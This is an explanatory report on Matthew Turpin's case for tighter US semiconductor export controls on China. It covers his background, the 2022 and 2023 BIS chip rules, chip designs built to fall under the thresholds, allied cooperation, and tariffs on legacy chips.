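# Matthew Turpin's case for tighter semiconductor export controls on China

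## Who is Matthew Turpin, and what do the US chip controls restrict?

Matthew Turpin is an American analyst of China policy, a retired Army officer and a former White House official. He argues that the United States should deny China the most advanced semiconductors, or chips, and the machines that make them. The US government has moved a long way in that direction since 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. BIS handles export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, and the second Trump administration has tightened some and loosened others. Officials, chip companies and researchers still disagree about whether the policy works.

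### From the Army to Palantir

Turpin spent more than 22 years in the US Army, mostly in combat units, and also taught history at West Point. His posts related to China came late in his military career. According to the Hoover Institution's staff profile, *Matthew Turpin*, he was chief of crisis planning from 2010 to 2013 at Pacific Command in Honolulu, which oversaw American forces in the region that includes China and Taiwan. From 2013 to 2017 he advised the chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the two most senior US military officers, on China. The military work closest to his later argument about chips also dates from those years, when he helped the deputy secretary of defense with the Defense Innovation Initiative, a programme on what great-power rivalry meant for the Pentagon and what part new technology should play in defence.

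He left the Army in 2017 as a lieutenant colonel. In 2018 and 2019 he was both director for China at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and senior adviser on China to the Secretary of Commerce. Eventscase's *Matt Turpin*, a conference biography, describes him as a Commerce official who served at the White House until August 2019. His job was to get the departments to agree on China policy and carry it out, and he led several negotiations for the United States. He had therefore worked in the department that writes the export controls, but he left three years before a different administration wrote the October 2022 rule.

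Turpin is a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and a senior adviser at Palantir Technologies, which sells data-analysis and AI software to customers including the US military and intelligence agencies. (The 21st Century China Center's university profile, *Matt Turpin*, also gives his Palantir title as senior counselor.) He advises Palantir's chief executive on geopolitical shifts. In *Foreign Competitive Threats to American Innovation and Economic Leadership*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Turpin (2023) disclosed both affiliations and added that "the views I express here today are my own". Palantir does not make chips, so it loses no chip sales to the controls. It does earn money from the military competition that Turpin writes about, which makes the affiliation relevant, though nothing suggests that it determines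 his views.

### What he has put on record

Turpin's best-documented statements all date from April to August 2023, after the first chip rule and before its revision that October. Some of them are not about chips.

The testimony, which he gave on 18 April 2023 to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property, is about theft. Turpin describes a Chinese state campaign of espionage, forced technology transfer and market manipulation, and cites a commission's estimate that it costs the United States more than $300 billion a year. He makes four requests:

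- The government should find out who benefits from stolen technology, and not stop at the people and firms that steal it.
- Police, intelligence agencies, trade negotiators, the Defense Department and private companies should share what they know about Chinese methods.
- Companies should have a legal duty to disclose their losses, because too many treat theft as a cost of doing business.
- The United States should stop importing goods that benefit from stolen technology, and should hit the beneficiaries and those who help them with financial sanctions, export restrictions and other penalties.

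He concedes that the penalties would hurt American companies and that Beijing would retaliate.

Chips appear in two of the five charts attached to the testimony but not in its text. One chart covers the attempted purchase of Aixtron, a German company whose machines make semiconductors for LEDs and solar cells. A Chinese customer cancelled a large order in 2015, Aixtron's share price fell, and in May 2016 an investment fund with ties to that customer offered to buy the company. President Obama blocked the deal in December 2016. The other chart covers Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip company for which a private equity fund backed by Chinese state money offered $1.3 billion. President Trump blocked that purchase in September 2017. In both cases a government stopped the sale of a company, which is a different power from stopping the sale of a product. The testimony is good evidence that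 Turpin thought case-by-case responses to China were inadequate, but it offers little support for any particular view about chip exports, since the export restrictions he requests there would punish wrongdoers and their helpers rather than apply to a whole country.

Turpin's work on chips is in *Silicon Triangle*, a 2023 report on the United States, Taiwan and China by a joint working group of the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society. He and Robert Daly, another China specialist, wrote its chapter on "nonmarket behavior", meaning subsidies, forced technology transfer and similar practices. As Turpin summarises it, the chapter's proposals are almost all trade policy, namely tariffs and duties on cheap Chinese chips of older types, imposed before those chips drive other makers out of business. He credits Daly with whatever is good in the chapter.

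That summary comes from an interview Turpin gave about the chapter to Kharis Templeman, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution. They recorded it in August 2023, the week President Biden signed an order restricting American investment in Chinese technology, and the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) podcast series released it on 22 September. Turpin talks directly about the October 2022 rule, what came before it and where it sets its limits. Of the three items from 2023, the interview is the most useful on export controls, though it is looser than a written account because it is a conversation.

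Since then he has written a good deal, mostly on other subjects, judging by the headlines. His free weekly newsletter collects reports on the Chinese Communist Party, and officials and China specialists read it avidly, according to *Matt Turpin on Trump Tariffs and Taiwan* (2025), The Wire China's introduction to an interview published that April. The eight issues from 3 August to 21 September 2025 have titles about trade negotiations, TikTok, the fall of Kabul and a Chinese diplomat who vanished (Turpin, *China Articles*, 2025). None of the titles mentions chips, though the issues themselves may discuss them.

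In July 2025, twenty former officials and policy analysts urged the Commerce Secretary to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025) include Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and others whose views are close to Turpin's. Turpin is not among them, so the letter is not a statement of his position, although he may well agree with all of it.

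### Why AI depends on a few kinds of chip

Training and running an AI model comes down to simple arithmetic on very large tables of numbers, repeated many times. An ordinary computer processor handles most tasks a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed to draw images, suits AI far better because it does thousands of small calculations at once. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The largest models need thousands of processors working together, so the speed of the links between chips matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips.

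Few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI processors sold outside China, and Huawei designs the best-known Chinese ones. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so TSMC in Taiwan manufactures their most advanced designs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory.

Even fewer companies make the tools. A factory builds a chip in layers by depositing thin films of material, printing a pattern on them with light and etching away the unwanted parts. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns, using extreme ultraviolet light. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the rest, and American companies dominate chip design software. Export controls are feasible only because supply is so concentrated.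 Since some of the main toolmakers are Dutch or Japanese, Washington also needs other governments to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for Congress, records that the Biden administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on tools with its own.

The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The number once measured a feature of the chip and is now mostly a marketing label, but a smaller number still means a newer process, which fits more transistors in the same area and uses less energy for each calculation. Leading AI processors are made with processes of about 5 nanometres and below. Legacy chips, at roughly 28 nanometres and above, go into cars, appliances and most weapons.

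### How an export licence works

An American company that wants to ship a sensitive product abroad looks it up on the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the product, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. If it needs one, it applies to BIS, which may start from a presumption of approval or denial, or judge each application on its merits.

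A licence requirement still allows the exports that BIS approves, so BIS can change what ships by changing how it treats applications, without altering a rule's list of controlled goods. In January 2026 it began case-by-case review of sales to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor, as the Institute for Progress reported in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The think tank estimates that the change could permit exports of up to a million chips.

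For years the main instrument against Chinese technology companies was the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations whose activities the government judges to conflict, or thinks might come to conflict, with American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them controlled goods, or many goods that would otherwise need no licence, must apply for one. BIS put Huawei on the list in May 2019, three months before Turpin left the White House. The Congressional Research Service calls this an "actor-based" approach. The control applies only to listed organisations, so a company that is not on the list can go on buying. Turpin makes the same complaint in the interview with the Hoover Institution, saying that when Washington restricted one company, a front company could replace it almost at once.

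The Entity List alone could also miss chips made abroad. American export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the United States, goods of American origin wherever they are, and foreign goods with enough American content. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan to a Chinese design may fall into none of these categories. The United States manufactures only about 10 percent of the world's integrated circuits (Phenomenal World, 2023), so controls that covered only American-made chips would have missed most of the market.

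The foreign direct product rule extends American control to a foreign-made item if the maker produced it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Almost every advanced chip factory in the world uses American tools, so the rule can cover almost every advanced chip. After BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, a foreign manufacturer that used American equipment needed a licence to make chips for Huawei, even if the factory was outside the United States and the chips never entered the country.

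### The rule of 7 October 2022

The October 2022 rule shifted the controls from named buyers to a country. Turpin describes it to the Hoover Institution as a block on China as a jurisdiction, and likens it to the controls the United States and its allies kept on the Soviet Union. His description fits the restrictions on AI chips well but fits those on chipmaking tools less well, because many of the tool restrictions depend on what a particular factory makes.

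BIS set a performance threshold for AI chips and required a licence to send any chip above it to any buyer in China, civilian or military. The requirement also covered computers containing such chips and, through a new version of the foreign direct product rule, chips from foreign factories. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading AI processors, exceeded the threshold. BIS also required licences for a wider range of goods if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer.

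BIS controls chipmaking tools in two ways. It put some specialised machines on the control list for China as a whole. For the much larger range of other equipment, parts and materials under American jurisdiction, it required a licence when the exporter knew the items would go to a Chinese factory making chips more advanced than a set limit, which differs for each of three types of chip.

| Type of chip | What it does | The factory needs licensed supplies if it makes |
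|---|---|---|
| Logic | Carries out calculations; includes AI processors | Chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors |
| DRAM | Holds data while a processor works on it; the basis of high-bandwidth memory | Chips at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| NAND | Stores data when the power is off | Chips with 128 or more layers |

Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the chip instead of lying flat, which lets designers pack them more tightly. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features in a memory chip. The controls limit NAND by number of layers because its makers add capacity mainly by stacking memory cells.

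Under this arrangement, the same etching machine can need a licence for one Chinese factory but not for another that makes only legacy chips. Turpin says in the interview that Washington drew its line at about 14 nanometres and left 28 nanometres and older alone because China could already make those chips. Licensing also depended on who owned the factory. BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for Chinese-owned advanced factories, but it judged applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries, such as the South Korean memory makers.

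The last main part of the rule covers people. These machines need constant adjustment, and a factory may get little out of one without the maker's engineers, so BIS barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of chips at the advanced Chinese factories without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. The ban applied even when the goods were wholly foreign, so an American engineer working for a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could need a US licence to service a machine with no American parts.

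BIS revised the rule in October 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the first performance threshold. The revision changed how BIS measures a chip and added detail to the controls on tools.

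## Why does Turpin want China denied advanced chips?

Turpin's case has two halves. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips, and the tools to make them, out of China altogether. He also wants it to prepare for Beijing's likely response, which is to overproduce older chips. The first half rests on five premises:

1. The United States and China are in a cold war.
2. Chips are a choke point for military power and for many civilian industries.
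3. American exporters cannot reliably separate civilian buyers in China from military ones.
4. Controls on named buyers fail because a new front company can replace a listed one, so controls must cover the whole country.
5. The allies that make chipmaking tools must join.

Most of this reasoning comes from Turpin's August 2023 interview, where he presents it in a less orderly way. The argument for acting forcefully instead of gradually comes from the chapter he wrote with Robert Daly.

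### A cold war as a condition

Turpin told the Hoover Institution that a cold war is a "condition" in which two rivals compete in every domain, from trade to ideology, while avoiding direct military conflict. He takes the idea from a 1945 essay by George Orwell, who thought nuclear weapons would make the great powers unconquerable and push their rivalry into other fields. Turpin thinks Beijing has long seen itself in this condition, because the Communist Party regards an international order that favours democracies as a threat to its survival. Economic separation comes later, as each side tries to rely less on the other while keeping the other dependent. He could imagine the condition ending if Beijing stopped trying to reshape that order, but he thought this unlikely.

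Turpin's description of a cold war is fairly accurate, even in a year of summits. In November 2026 Beijing extended its suspension of a 24 percent tariff on American goods, but only for two months, according to DIGITIMES's *China extends 24% US tariff suspension* (2026). The description is weaker as a premise for export controls, because a rivalry in everything short of war does not establish which trade to stop. Turpin also cites the October 2022 chip rule as evidence that a cold war has returned, but it would be circular to then use the cold war to justify the rule. The premise therefore has to rest on his other evidence, chiefly Beijing's industrial plans.

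### What advanced chips are for

In his Senate testimony, Turpin argues that deterrence depends on American forces fielding new technology first, because they may face opponents who are more numerous or closer to the battlefield. That requires "unequal access" to what American industry invents. Chips have been central to this since the first missile and space programmes, and Washington controlled their export from the beginning. They also go into cars, aircraft and consumer electronics (a smartphone has about 160 of them), so control over chips gives a country leverage over other industries too. Turpin says Beijing saw this vulnerability and put semiconductors at the centre of Made in China 2025, its 2015 industrial plan.

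Turpin says in the interview that an American destroyer built in the early 2000s runs on old chips, as do many military aircraft. If Chinese weapons are similar, denying China advanced chips does little to weaken the forces it already has. His case therefore has to rest on future capability, such as military AI and the computer simulation of new weapons. There is some evidence for this. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China policy, cites a New York Times investigation which found that more than a dozen Chinese state-affiliated entities had bought restricted chips. It adds that the Chinese military has used such chips for modelling related to nuclear weapons and stealth technology. The purchases also show that the controls leaked.

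### Civilian and military buyers

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the United States relaxed its export controls so that advanced chips could reach the Chinese factories that assembled much of the world's electronics. Turpin says China also used that access to get chips for its military.

Advocates of tighter controls usually cite Military-Civil Fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Turpin mentions neither in the testimony or the interview, though he told senators that the United States should consider holding China and its companies "collectively responsible". Marco Rubio, then a senator, cited Military-Civil Fusion when he called for BIS to adopt a presumption of denial for any export of critical technology to China.

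Chinese companies' legal duty to cooperate with the state makes a buyer's promise not to pass chips to the army less reliable, because the state can order the buyer to break it. The duty does not prove that every company passes on chips, but it is a good reason to stop relying on such promises for a product with serious military uses.

This reasoning has no natural limit, since almost anything useful to a country's economy is also useful to its army. Lind and Mastanduno describe the case for controls broadening in the same way during the Cold War. The Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon in 1976, argued for controlling even commercial computers because their spread would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Turpin does set a limit by leaving legacy chips uncontrolled, but he bases it on what China can already make, not on who might use the chips.

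### From named buyers to a whole country

The complaint about front companies is the best supported of the five premises. Lind and Mastanduno quote a think-tank study in which American officials say that Chinese and Russian buyers need "mere days" to set up a shell company, while exposing one may take years. A country-wide control avoids this problem inside China because it applies to every Chinese company. But Chinese buyers have also used dummy companies in India, Taiwan and Singapore, where exporters would still have to find out who the customer really is. The premise therefore shows that controls on named buyers are not enough, but it does not show that country-wide controls would be.

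Turpin's precedent for the controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies created it in 1949, and its members included most of NATO and Japan. It was not based on a treaty. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A related body applied controls to China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception. The members disbanded CoCom in 1994.

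It is hard to say how well CoCom worked. In 1978 the official who had directed the Pentagon's export control effort estimated that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The two estimates do not measure the same thing. Members also weakened the system, making thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. In the best-known violation, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviets milling machines that made quieter submarine propellers.

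Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union held itself back more than CoCom held it back. The Soviets obtained a great deal of Western technology, but their planned economy could not absorb it or spread it from one factory to the next. Chinese companies can do both. This seems to me the most damaging point against the comparison, because a leak does far more harm when the recipient can copy and improve on what it gets.

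### Getting the allies to join

In August 2023 Turpin thought the Biden administration had been "relatively successful" at persuading other governments to match its controls. He described a process like CoCom's with Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and increasingly with South Korea.

Washington negotiates export controls with each allied government separately, and there is no common list of restricted goods. Lind and Mastanduno note that Chinese companies stockpiled chips and machines after the American announcement and before the allies acted. South Korean firms cut their exports to comply with American rules, but Seoul passed no matching controls of its own. The allies also have much more to lose than they did during the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and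 Taiwan.

Matthew Pottinger, who also supports the controls, has a chapter in the same Hoover Institution book as Turpin's on using chipmaking tools and their subsystems to deter Beijing. He accepts that this could cost American and allied firms a lot and even slow the industry's progress worldwide, but thinks it could help prevent a war. The second Trump administration adopted the aim of allied alignment in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for pressing allies not to "backfill", or take the orders that American companies must refuse. Feith, a former Trump administration official, has since pointed out that the government has yet to do this. Turpin is right that the policy needs the allies, but of his five premises, allied cooperation is the one Washington has the least power to bring about.

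### Exports, acquisitions and investment

Blocking exports of a product leaves China two other ways to get it. A Chinese investor can buy the American company that makes it, or American investors can put money and expertise into a new Chinese company that will make the same thing. Turpin wants the government to control all three routes together.

Washington could already block foreign purchases of American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of government departments, has reviewed foreign acquisitions since the 1970s, and it recommended that Trump block the Lattice deal. There were few controls on American investment in China until August 2023, when President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict investment in certain Chinese work on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Turpin called the order a "tentative first step" and said it was not nearly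 enough. The Treasury would need about a year to write the rules, and he thought the government had studied the problem long enough to move faster. He also thought Congress should put the restrictions on a firmer legal footing, as it had once done for the Committee on Foreign Investment. Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, criticized the order more harshly, saying it had very large loopholes.

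The Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025, and Congress wrote investment restrictions into law that December. It is unclear how much these restrictions deny China, since money is not what its chip industry most lacks. Lind and Mastanduno put the Chinese government's main chip investment fund at $50 billion. A better argument for restricting investment is that American investors also bring expertise and contacts. Turpin also wanted to persuade companies in general not to concentrate their business in China.

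### Will Beijing "double down"?

In their chapter of the Hoover Institution book, Daly and Turpin address the worry that Beijing will simply "double down" if the United States shuts China out. They answer that reassurance has a poor record and that the time for cautious gradualism has passed. They conclude that policy should be "more exclusionary rather than less".

The reply works against anyone who wants to return to the policy of the 1990s, when Washington relaxed its controls and Beijing did not give up its ambitions in return. But the failure of reassurance rules out only one alternative to denial and does not show that denial works. Wessner (2026) offers another alternative in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, which argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and would combine targeted restrictions with sustained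 investment in American innovation. The record of reassurance is also mixed, because years of open trade helped make Chinese electronics factories dependent on foreign chips, and denial now exploits that dependence.

In the testimony, Turpin wants to make the consequences of theft more severe until the Communist Party changes its behaviour. The policy fails at that aim if China doubles down instead. If the aim is only to keep China behind, the policy can still succeed, though the harm from China doubling down must be weighed against the delay.

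Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, published on 2 December 2026, illustrates the trade-off by comparing two American policies. Under one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent AI computing power through large American cloud companies. Under the other, it enforces strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access. The figures are the paper's estimates of what the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all computing power available to Chinese firms would be in 2030.

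| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict denial | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict denial gives the larger lead in both columns. But if denial itself makes Chinese production grow fast, and production would otherwise have grown slowly, the right comparison is between the bottom right of the table and the top left. The lead is fivefold in both cells, so by this measure denial would have gained nothing by 2030. The answer to the question Daly and Turpin raise can therefore determine whether denial increases the lead, and the poor record of reassurance does not provide that answer.

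They could better answer that Beijing was already trying as hard as it could. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy, reports in its *Notice of Action* (2025) on Chinese chips that Chinese authorities issued more than 100 plans for the industry over 25 years. Their last published target was 56 percent of international sales and 80 percent of sales at home. The Congressional Research Service also notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance. Denying China chips could therefore do little to make its government try harder. It could still change what Chinese companies do, because a firm that can buy the best foreign chips has little reason to put up with worse domestic ones, whatever the government plans.

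### The glut of older chips

Turpin expects China to respond to controls on advanced chips by investing in legacy ones.

A new chip is expensive to develop and at first sells in small numbers because few products use it, so its maker pays for the research out of sales of older chips. If Beijing subsidises Chinese factories to build more capacity than the market needs, the price of older chips would fall below what they cost anyone else to make. Suppose a chip costs 80 cents to make and sells for a dollar, and the maker spends 15 of the remaining 20 cents on research. If a subsidised rival offers the same chip for 70 cents, the maker must either match the price and lose 10 cents on every chip or lose the customer, and either way it loses the money for research. Eventually the unsubsidised companies would leave the market, and everyone would depend on China for the chips in their cars and warships.

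Most consumer electronics are assembled in China, so Beijing can also press manufacturers to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones. Turpin points to Beijing's action against Micron's memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix were picking up Micron's lost business in 2023, but he expected Chinese suppliers to replace them eventually.

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, made a similar argument about research money in *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021), some 20 months before the October 2022 rule. It argued that Chinese subsidies helped weaker innovators grow at the expense of better ones. That supports the mechanism but weakens the claim that denying China chips triggers it, since the subsidies came first. The link to research money is also weaker in AI than Turpin suggests, because Nvidia funds its research by selling AI processors and TSMC now earns most of its revenue from its newest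 processes. The danger of dependence is easier to defend, though China is still some way from controlling supply. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade group, put China's share of the world's capacity for fabricating chips of all kinds at roughly 20 percent, and its share of assembly, packaging and testing at nearly 40 percent.

### Duties before the damage

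Export controls cannot take away what China already knows how to make, so Daly and Turpin turn to import policy. Anti-dumping duties offset unfairly low prices, and countervailing duties offset foreign subsidies. Turpin objects that both normally come too late, after companies have lost sales and workers. American law does allow duties against a threatened injury, but the threat must be imminent and not conjectural. He and Daly would impose the duties before the injury occurs. Turpin also suggests tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR act against unfair foreign practices that burden American commerce. If duties fail, the next step in the chapter is to ban the imports.

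The Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World's Factory*, a set of proposals on legacy chips, concludes that fully excluding Chinese hardware from American and allied markets is probably impossible, even if other suppliers become competitive. One difficulty is that many Chinese chips arrive inside finished goods, where customs officers don't see them.

The Biden administration opened a Section 301 investigation of Chinese legacy chips on 23 December 2024. The investigation also covered legacy chips inside products such as cars and medical devices, according to *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. Beijing declined to hold consultations. A year later, in line with Turpin's view, USTR found that China had targeted the industry for dominance with "massive and persistent" state support, and that foreign firms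 were losing sales and underinvesting as a result.

USTR then set the new tariff at zero. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. An older 50 percent tariff on Chinese chips, from an investigation of forced technology transfer, stays in place. Transport Topics' *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* connects the delay to the tariff truce. The new tariff covers chips, wafers and similar components, but not the cars and appliances that contain them. When the new rate takes effect, nearly four years will have passed since Turpin called the damage "entirely predictable" and asked for duties in advance.

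Broader tariffs may come sooner. In comments to USTR in 2026, Kilcrease and Gertz, of the Center for a New American Security, argued for acting in some cases against China's growing market share even where excess capacity is not the cause, which comes close to Turpin's idea of acting early. That November USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, including China, burdened American commerce. China faces a proposed rise in duties of 15 to 20 percent, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has separately promised a broad tariff on semiconductors that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States. Neither measure quite matches what Daly and Turpin proposed, because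 the November duties respond to overcapacity in manufacturing generally, and Lutnick's tariff would depend on where a company builds its factories, whether or not Beijing had subsidised its chips.

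## What gaps did the 2022 and 2023 rules leave, and can Commerce enforce them?

In April 2023, six months after the first chip rule, Turpin told senators that China was exploiting the "gaps and seams" in American protections faster than Washington could adapt. He meant the whole system, including investment screening and criminal law, and gave front companies as an example. The chip rule applied to all of China, so it dealt with front companies there but not in other countries. Nvidia could also design chips to fall just under the rule's limit, and the rule included delays and exemptions.

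### Delays and exemptions

BIS needs about a year to update its chip controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*. It has to consult other departments, American industry and allied governments, and the updated rules run to more than 200 pages. Meanwhile, Chinese companies look for loopholes and stockpile. By ASML's figures, China's share of its machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, when the company could still ship some models that the Dutch government was about to restrict. Some of those sales filled a backlog of older orders, so not all of them were stockpiling.

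Hong Kong was another early weakness. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia to stop selling the A100 and H100 to China without a licence, weeks before BIS issued the general rule. But it let Nvidia keep handling orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023, according to a company filing quoted by Gamers Nexus. The permission did not cover sales to Chinese customers, but it meant that for a year restricted chips passed through a territory that American export law treats as part of China.

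Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their memory in Chinese factories, and BIS did not want to cripple them. In October 2022 it exempted them from the tool restrictions for a year. It made the exemption open-ended a year later and withdrew it at the end of 2025. Both companies now depend on annual licences, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* notes.

In an end-use check, American officials visit a buyer to confirm who has an item and what it is for. In China these visits need Beijing's consent, and in October 2022 BIS began threatening to put companies on its lists if the Chinese government blocked them. Daly and Turpin feared that Beijing could reopen a channel for imports by cooperating. The fear is reasonable, since an inspector can confirm only where a chip is on the day of the visit.

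### Designing chips to fit the rule

The best-known gap came from the numerical thresholds in the 2022 rule, which required a licence for an AI chip only if it met two conditions. First, the trillions of operations it could perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to equal at least 4,800. Second, it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

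Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (624 × 8). Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both tests. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400. The A800 still scored 4,992, but it failed the second test and so needed no licence. Nvidia later slowed the H100's links in the same way to make the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts the H800's links at 300 gigabytes a second, while engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek give 400, both well below the limit.

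Slower links between chips hamper the training of large models, but good engineers can make up for some of the lost performance. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test. It kept the multiplication, now called "total processing performance", and required a licence for any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more, which covered the A800 and H800. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and sold them together. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

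BIS created a second tier below that line, for chips that exporters may sell to China only after notifying the bureau, which can then require a licence application. A chip falls into this tier if it scores at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below both limits. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) lists its speed as 296 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 2,368 (296 × 8). Dividing that by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. The score is only 32 points below the limit of 2,400, which is unlikely to be an accident.

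| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence needed under 2022 rule? | Licence needed under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 300 or 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has the same link speed as the H100 because BIS no longer counted link speed. BIS had never counted memory speed, and the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer, because the processor has to read much of the model from memory again for each word. The H20 is therefore good for running a large model, though it is poor for training one.

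Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* urged BIS to stop H20 shipments and write a new rule for chips used to run models. Shortly afterwards, in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports violated the separate restrictions on supercomputers, though the Trump administration later allowed sales again. BIS had already put high-bandwidth memory under country-wide control in December 2024, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains, but that control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, as the H20's is.

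In December 2023, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". BIS had taken about a year to control the A800, and it later took more than a year to stop the H20.

Turpin did not mention the A800 in his August 2023 interview, though Nvidia had been selling it for nine months. The 14-nanometre limit he mentioned applies to factories. If BIS had applied it to finished chips, the A800 and H20 would have needed licences, since TSMC makes them with much newer processes. So would the processor in nearly every modern smartphone, and China assembles most of those phones. A performance threshold avoids that problem, but designers can build chips that stay below it.

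### Tools, parts and foreign factories

The gaps in the tool controls are harder to quantify. A Chinese company can run legacy and advanced lines on the same site, and an exporter who ships an etching machine for the legacy line has little way of knowing whether it will end up on the advanced one. The 2022 rule also restricted American parts for Chinese toolmakers, but a Japanese or German supplier could often sell them equivalents with no American content.

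BIS tried to narrow these gaps in December 2024, when it controlled more types of equipment and extended the foreign direct product rule to more tools made abroad. But it exempted tools from Japan and the Netherlands, relying on those governments' own controls. Where those controls are looser, a Chinese factory can still buy tools or get them repaired.

Exporters have violated even the older controls on named buyers, and they did not need an ingenious loophole to do it. BIS imposed a run of heavy penalties in early 2026 after long investigations, and Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, reports that almost every case involved goods sent to SMIC. SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker. It has been on the Entity List since 2020 and is one of the best-known companies on it.

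A Chinese company can also have a foreign factory make chips from its design. Processor parts that TSMC made for a Chinese design firm turned up in Huawei's AI chips in 2024. In January 2025 BIS responded with a presumption that advanced logic chips need a licence unless the designer is approved or the factory can show that the chip is harmless. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a factory can show this, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

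### Chinese companies outside China

A country-wide control has to define which buyers count as Chinese. For AI chips, the October 2023 rule requires a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, wherever the buyer is. On paper, selling these chips to a Chinese internet company's subsidiary in Malaysia has required a licence since November 2023.

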